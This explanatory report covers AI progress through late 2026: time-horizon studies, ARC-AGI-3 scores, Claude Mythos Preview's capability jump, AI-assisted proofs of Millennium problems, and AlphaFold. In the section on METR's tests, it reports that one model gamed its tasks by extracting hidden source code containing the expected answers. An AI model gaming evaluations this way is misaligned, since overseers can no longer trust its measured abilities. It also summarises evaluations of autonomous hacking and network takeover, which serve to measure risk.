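Success falls more slowly with task length in the MIT data than in METR's. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, the MIT data imply that it would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long, while the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data implies about 34%. They found that workers' poor estimates of task length could explain the gap only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5.

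When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement at every length greatly extends the time horizon, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate. In the MIT data, which show this pattern, the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. If success fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's curve, the same yearly improvement would double the horizon only about every eleven months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

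Surges are more likely on other kinds of tasks than on those in this study. Each task came with all the information needed, and the model replied once, in no more than 700 words, without opening a file or running a program. In a short written answer, an early mistake has few chances to ruin what follows, so the arithmetic of the 100-step task hardly applies. The curve was almost as flat for jobs in computing and mathematics as for the whole sample, so the subject alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. The two results are compatible if AI improves gradually at written work and more suddenly at long chains of dependent steps. AI research involves both, but building and running experiments is closer to what METR tests.

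ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) gave the April forecast of 80% to 95% success on most of these tasks by 2029. The July version forecasts 88% to 97% by 2030, with a warning that progress may slow. Progress at that pace would still change office work a great deal within a few years.

### ARC-AGI-3 between March and November 2026

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, rose from almost nothing to above the average person's in a few months. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them solved all its levels without having seen it before. The best frontier model at launch scored 0.5%.

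| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The two November scores come from *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

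The scoring rule exaggerates the climb. A level's score is the number of moves a fairly good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. A model could therefore finish every game and still score 4%. Later levels also count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth five times as much as the first. The forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that such a score is informative mainly near human level. The "100%" for humans means only that people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

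But the models of early 2026 had problems beyond slow play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games and found that they mostly failed to understand what they were playing. They would notice that a button rotated an object but never work out what the rotation was for. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they passed a level by luck and carried a wrong theory into the next one.

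Some of the failure came from the test setup. OpenAI found that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general settings like these as fair, but not tools made for the test.

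ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months that better memory settings cannot explain.

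The models themselves played differently. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that in July the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Astra went further and wrote itself compact, almost algebraic notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. With its memory features on, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model that grasps a game tends to play it about as efficiently as a person, while one that does not makes no progress. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The squared score makes the change from one state to the other look abrupt. Smaller models still scored low in October, when ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, although it scored 61% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series.

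It is less clear why the models improved. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but Anthropic has not explained the gain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called training aimed at such games a plausible explanation. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained earlier models on large numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It tried to prevent a repeat by making most of the new games private and unlike the public ones. This protects against memorised solutions, but less well against practice at learning unfamiliar games, and such practice may also help with other tasks.

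ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", though not AGI. Astra's gain on Epoch AI's broad index was much smaller. Each ARC-AGI-3 game requires exploration, memory, a correct theory and a plan, and a model weak in any of these will score close to zero. The test could therefore have missed much of the progress before September. Its games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize is still looking for a way to test open-ended invention.

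## Claude Mythos Preview, a possible jump in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it would not put on general sale. Anthropic reported "a striking leap in scores" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and many observers interpreted this as a discontinuity. Anthropic, METR, Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each measured the gain in a different way. Anthropic has released several models since, so researchers can check whether progress returned to its earlier trend.

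### A model for selected partners

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted the model mainly because of its skill at hacking. In tests, Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Because this skill can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. It set these limits under a programme called Project Glasswing, although its safety policy did not require them.

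The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Partners who already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

### Five months ahead on Anthropic's index

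Anthropic measured the general gain on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI covers hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it published a straight line fitted to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, a jump equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

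The figure depends on which date counts as the release. The public could buy Anthropic's earlier models when they came out, but could not buy a Mythos-class model until 9 June. By then the line had risen by more than two points, and the same score would have been only about three months ahead.

Anthropic also compared the slope of its trend before and after a break. The trend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep after the break, depending on where the break was placed. The 4.3 figure comes from placing it at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's score largely determines the result. The 1.86 figure comes from placing it at Opus 4.5, in late 2025. That is also when nostalgebraist found that the pace of Anthropic's models had roughly doubled, so part of the apparent jump may belong to a speed-up that was already under way.

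The score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to test a model at this level. Anthropic called the error bars "quite large" and said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

### METR's test runs out of long tasks

METR's test had too few long tasks for its time horizon to be a good independent check. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval. When it added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer.

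In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours and predicted about 40 for Mythos Preview, based on its AECI score. The longest METR task takes about 30 hours, so a result of "16 hours or more" could mean anything from almost no gain to a near tripling.

The problem was worse by June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust.

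The time horizon estimates are also uncertain because they depend on modelling assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the calculation would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would raise the 80% horizons.

### Scores on hacking tests

The clearest evidence of a jump comes from hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one scale. Most of them test exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

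Some people had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI found that this was because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received, and because both models were close to the maximum score on some of the tests.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much more, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than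 at finding them.

AISI tested whether models could take over simulated company networks. The first, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The second is called Cooling Tower. The table gives the number of complete successes in ten attempts.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
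| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

The change from no successes to three reflects a smaller improvement in the average number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. As with the 100-step task, a moderate improvement in getting through the steps can take a model from never finishing to finishing fairly often. The networks were also easier than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

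AISI also measures time horizons for shorter hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both had time horizons well above both trends. The size of the gap is unknown because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Because they came from different companies, a fluke in Anthropic's training is unlikely to fully explain the gain in hacking.

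### Size, chance or a faster pace

An unusually large training run could explain much of the general gain. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Todd estimates that this was about five times the previous price and takes it as a sign that the model was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic may have brought forward gains it would otherwise have made later, and it cannot keep multiplying the size of its models by five every few months. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, agreed that the model fits the trend once you account for its size and the time elapsed. But he thought that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself.

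Chance and Anthropic catching up with its rivals are also plausible explanations. A single score can easily be high by chance, and Anthropic had been behind its rivals on Epoch AI's public index. Todd cites an outside estimate that puts Mythos Preview on the industry's trend once its AECI score is converted to the public scale. A commenter attributes the conversion to Ramez Naam, one of the doubters in the explosion debate. The conversion is rough because the two indexes share few tests, but if it is right, the jump was almost entirely in Anthropic's own progress rather than the field's.

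A third possibility is that models are learning general skills of planning and correcting mistakes, which would help them with tasks of any length and keep time horizons growing faster. A commenter on Todd's essay doubts this, because a junior programmer who can manage a task of several weeks is not ready to lead a project of several years.

The explanation for the jump that matters most for an intelligence explosion is that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic rejects this explanation. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made these without significant help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. But the timing supports Anthropic's account, since any help must have come from earlier, weaker models. Mythos Preview's own contributions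 to research could only show up in later models.

Todd favours size and chance, without ruling out the other two. The models that followed provide a partial test.

### Whether progress returned to the old line

A jump raises a trend once, while a steeper slope adds to the gain every month. If Anthropic's models jumped by 5.8 AECI points and then continued at 13.6 points a year, they would stay 5.8 points above the old trend. If the pace doubled instead, with no jump, they would be 5.8 points ahead after about five months, 13.6 after a year and 27 after two. The two cases look much the same at five months, so later releases are better evidence of which one happened than Mythos Preview's own score.

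Progress at first seemed to return to the trend from before Mythos Preview, as Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on it. But Opus models are a cheaper class than Mythos, and neither of these two beat Mythos Preview. Their scores fit the explanation that size caused the jump, because models of ordinary size would then stay on the earlier trend.

Opus 5's score was harder to explain by model size. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend, with 162.1 points, compared with 161.3 for the larger Mythos 5. The 0.8-point difference is not meaningful, because the 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, which is wider than the April jump. Anthropic saw no further change in the slope of the trend, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

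If Anthropic had only brought later gains forward, its best score would have stopped rising until the earlier trend, at 13.6 points a year, caught up in early September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, on 1 September. A review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts the model's AECI score "right on its Mythos-era trend", so Anthropic had apparently not lost its lead over the earlier trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model equalled or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding at roughly half the cost per task.

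Claude Mythos Preview probably made a modest jump in general ability, equal to three to five months of progress, and held a lead until at least September. Its jump in exploiting software flaws was probably somewhat larger. The scores are too uncertain to tell whether Anthropic's pace of progress also rose permanently in April.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The case for a change of slope is much stronger for 2024. Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI progress had accelerated. The test used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

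The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They judged each curve by fitting it to the earliest models, checking its predictions for the next six months, then adding one more model and repeating the process.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts overall came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. "Reasoning" is a loose label here, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

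WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under those conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the test could have missed a change. But the other three measures are all weighted towards tasks that a computer can check, so the acceleration may be narrower than it appears from three results out of four.

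Over a few years, a change in the rate of progress can matter far more than a jump the size of Mythos Preview's. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, estimates that the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to about three and a half. After two years at the faster pace, time horizons would be about ten times as long as they would have been at the old one. That equals two extra years of progress at the old rate, without a jump in any single month. The essay predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

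Epoch AI's test cannot settle whether that will happen. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted the data well, so the record up to April 2026 fits either one lasting change of pace or a continuing acceleration.

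## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026, where AI took over much of the proving

Epoch AI's evidence of faster progress comes mainly from tasks that a computer can check, and mathematics has many such tasks. In 2025 the best models won gold medals in a contest for school pupils. By late November 2026, AI systems had helped settle two of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the original seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

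AI's contributions to research in 2025 were small. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months. Early in 2026, models began to solve problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sceptics suspected that nobody had seriously tried those particular problems, an explanation that was plausible until May.

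| 2026 | Problem | What the proof established |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | False |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth fluid motion can break down |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | True |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | True |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős guessed in 1946 that this number grows only barely faster than n, but an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than his guess allowed. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a transformation made of polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to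 verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

In October, OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method is likely to beat the standard approximations even slightly. OpenAI released hundreds of results that month. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, put the number at 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta count of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

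### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous instead of following its molecules. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term νΔu represents friction, which spreads the motion out again. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts smoothly can overcome friction and reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean that the equations fail as a model of fluids.

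OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force, while the fluid's energy stays finite. The singularity is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. Just before the singularity forms, the terms of the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

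OpenAI's staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups tried to prove and to disprove that fluids stay smooth. Staff also included some easier problems, such as the same question for a fluid with no friction and no outside force, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

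The agents built on work by human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had a singularity in the frictionless equations, but the stacking made the outside force too rough to meet the prize's conditions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working from the same research with several AI models, had found a singularity with a smooth force for the frictionless equations by late August. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their use of its products. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw the work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from it had helped to train its models.

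GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later found, in a paper Torres summarises, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but the computer's check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result that needs no outside force, though their write-up was incomplete.

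### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that every point where the function equals zero, apart from some easily located ones, has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a smooth estimate. If he is right, the error is at most about √x times the logarithm of x, so it has at most roughly half as many digits as the number of primes.

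Two partial results came first. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member who was not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The attempt failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros are all at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie. Human experts had already worked through that proof.

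Neither result implies the full hypothesis, and few people expected a proof of it so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, along with a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions.

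Alpöge did more to direct the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than OpenAI's staff had done for Navier–Stokes, so the year's most famous result is not the best example of AI working alone. By his own account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. The work took months of repeated attempts, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

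The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Within a day, volunteers had completed the four checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools compared the theorem proved in the code with the one in the library, in case someone had altered a definition. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also checked the logic. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

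People made only the first of these judgements by reading and thinking. It is also the only one a computer cannot make, because no program can tell whether a formal sentence captures an informal idea.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with three AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results announced on 20 November by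 how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last.

### Why mathematics moved first

An unreliable prover is useful if its proofs are easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. Without a checker, finding the few good proofs among thousands of plausible failures could take longer than solving the problem by hand. Lean makes the good proofs easy to find. It can also identify the step that fails, so a model can repair that step instead of losing the whole argument, as it would in the 100-step task where any mistake is fatal.

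Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI now does that too. In August, Claude agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

Developers can use the same checks in reinforcement learning, so models no longer learn only by imitating human writing. METR suggests in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that this change may explain how quickly AI began to make discoveries. As recently as April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel complained that language models knew almost everything but, as far as he knew, had not discovered anything.

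Broad knowledge also helps, because many open problems can be solved with a technique from a distant field, and few people know enough fields to try them all. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord praised the unit distance result for connecting two areas that nobody had known were related. A company can also put many agents on one problem. If all 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes group had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. Agents duplicate one another's work, so the real equivalent is surely much smaller, but no university could assemble even a small fraction of that for one week.

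Most sciences lack some of these advantages. A chemist with 5,000 candidate theories may need 5,000 experiments.

### Ord's objection, and what Riemann might settle

Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that automating proof would leave the deepest work to people. Machines have already taken over arithmetic, and then much of algebra, without ending mathematics. Ord places choosing what to prove above proving it. There are more possible one-line statements than particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones without guidance. Being able to judge a given question isn't enough either, because there are too many to judge. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions without generating the rest.

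Founding new fields ranks higher still. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions that nobody could previously state. Ord thinks the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. He saw very little evidence that AI could do either kind of work, and noted that developers have no good benchmark or training signal for it. He allowed that this might change, and that the change might come quickly.

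One of Ord's supporting arguments is weaker. He measures the work of finding a question by its information content. A theorem is a yes-or-no question plus a one-bit answer, so nearly all its information was already in the question. But information content measures the length of a statement, not the effort needed to settle it. Riemann's question fits on one line, yet answering it took 167 years.

Two weeks after the essay, AI solved Navier–Stokes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepts Ord's description of what AI lacks but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or start new fields. Patel also concedes that mathematicians mostly want understanding, and that a list of solved conjectures is a poor substitute for it, but he thinks AI research is different in this respect.

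The autumn results are consistent with Ord's view, since people posed all the problems, some of them more than a century ago. But they make the line between proving and inventing harder to draw. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. If Alpöge and Claude's proof contains a new theory, then producing it involved at least part of the work Ord reserved for people. Early readers say it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which sounds more like connecting existing ideas than creating a new theory. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof contains a completely new construction. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns against assuming that AI is inherently unable to pose problems or build theories, and nobody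 has yet tested AI on either task nearly as rigorously as on proofs.

If AI keeps solving stated problems this fast, good questions will become scarce. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician, predicted in August that AI would settle 99% of current questions by the end of the year and that people would understand few of the answers. METR calls this an extreme view. Even much slower progress would use up problems that had guided whole fields. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He explained that the problem's value had never been in better weather forecasts. Alpöge felt the loss of "a principal guiding light", but also saw the start of something far greater across science (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis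 Using Claude*).

### Discovery rates up to the summer of 2026

A few famous proofs could appear without any change in the overall rate of discovery. In August, METR used public records to look for such a change in three areas, taking January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

Security changed the most. In curl, where Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw, reported vulnerabilities rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, they rose from 6 to 39 by early August. The number of vulnerabilities in the more serious categories grew less, as did the number that attackers were known to have used. In one database, flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while reported flaws rose by 45%. Attacks can follow a discovery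 by months or years, so part of that gap may close.

The evidence from mathematics was weaker. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv, the main site for papers before formal publication, in January and 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three entries in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture and two from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, one of them only in part. Previously, mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Green's list. Solutions to Erdős problems had accelerated too, but their dates are unreliable and an earlier rise in 2024 has no good explanation.

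METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people compete to make a program faster or a result tighter. It followed seven measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. AI had contributed five improvements to the language-model contest, but they made up a fairly small share of the progress. This is some evidence against the view that AI will speed up its own development, because training a small model faster is a small version of what AI companies do. But those companies also have the most reason to keep discoveries secret in this area, so progress may be accelerating inside them without appearing in public results.

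*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked at ordinary papers rather than records and famous problems, using arXiv's catalogue for the past twenty years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other large fields had accelerated slightly at most. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Established authors appeared on more papers, but mainly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit among co-authors, output per person was roughly flat.

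Brand also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs. Errors that AI can catch had, if anything, become more common in 2025, including slips in algebra that a model could easily fix. They should have become rarer if mathematicians were using AI to check their work before posting it, so Brand suspects that many weren't. He adds that researchers have limited attention for what the models produce, and that running many agents is expensive.

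The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Brand published in June, and the number of new combinatorics papers was still close to its 2025 average in January. Both studies also came before the autumn. METR's note listed six Millennium problems as open, and a repeat in December would count two of them as solved, compared with only one in the previous quarter of a century. We would need a new version of Brand's study to know whether the typical mathematician now proves more or makes fewer mistakes.

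## Biology and medicine, where discovery waits on experiments

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, which is a large part of why AI moved so fast in mathematics in 2026. Biologists usually have to check an idea by growing cells, crystallising proteins or treating patients, and these experiments take time however good the idea is. Biology has still had one of the clearest AI-driven jumps of any science, on a problem for which biologists had already done decades of experiments.

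### AlphaFold at the 2020 CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests how well computers predict the shape from the sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose structures nobody has published, and the judges do not know who made which prediction.

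CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. The judges lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall shape about 50, and predictions as accurate as an experiment above 95.

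*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that predictions barely improved between 2002 and 2016. Neural networks then raised the best scores on hard proteins from about 40 to over 60 in 2018. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins tested. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next best predictions scored below 60.

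One judge remarked that this anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also judges, proposed a test that nobody could cheat on, using a microbe's receptor whose structure they had failed to work out despite having X-ray data on it for almost a decade. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and a good enough guess at the shape can supply it. With AlphaFold2's prediction, they solved the structure easily.

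AlphaFold2 relied partly on a clue from evolution. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related species, they are probably touching in the folded shape. Earlier programs used such clues to estimate distances and then built a shape from them in a separate step. DeepMind trained a single network to go from the sequence to the finished shape, so training could adjust every stage to make the final shape more accurate.

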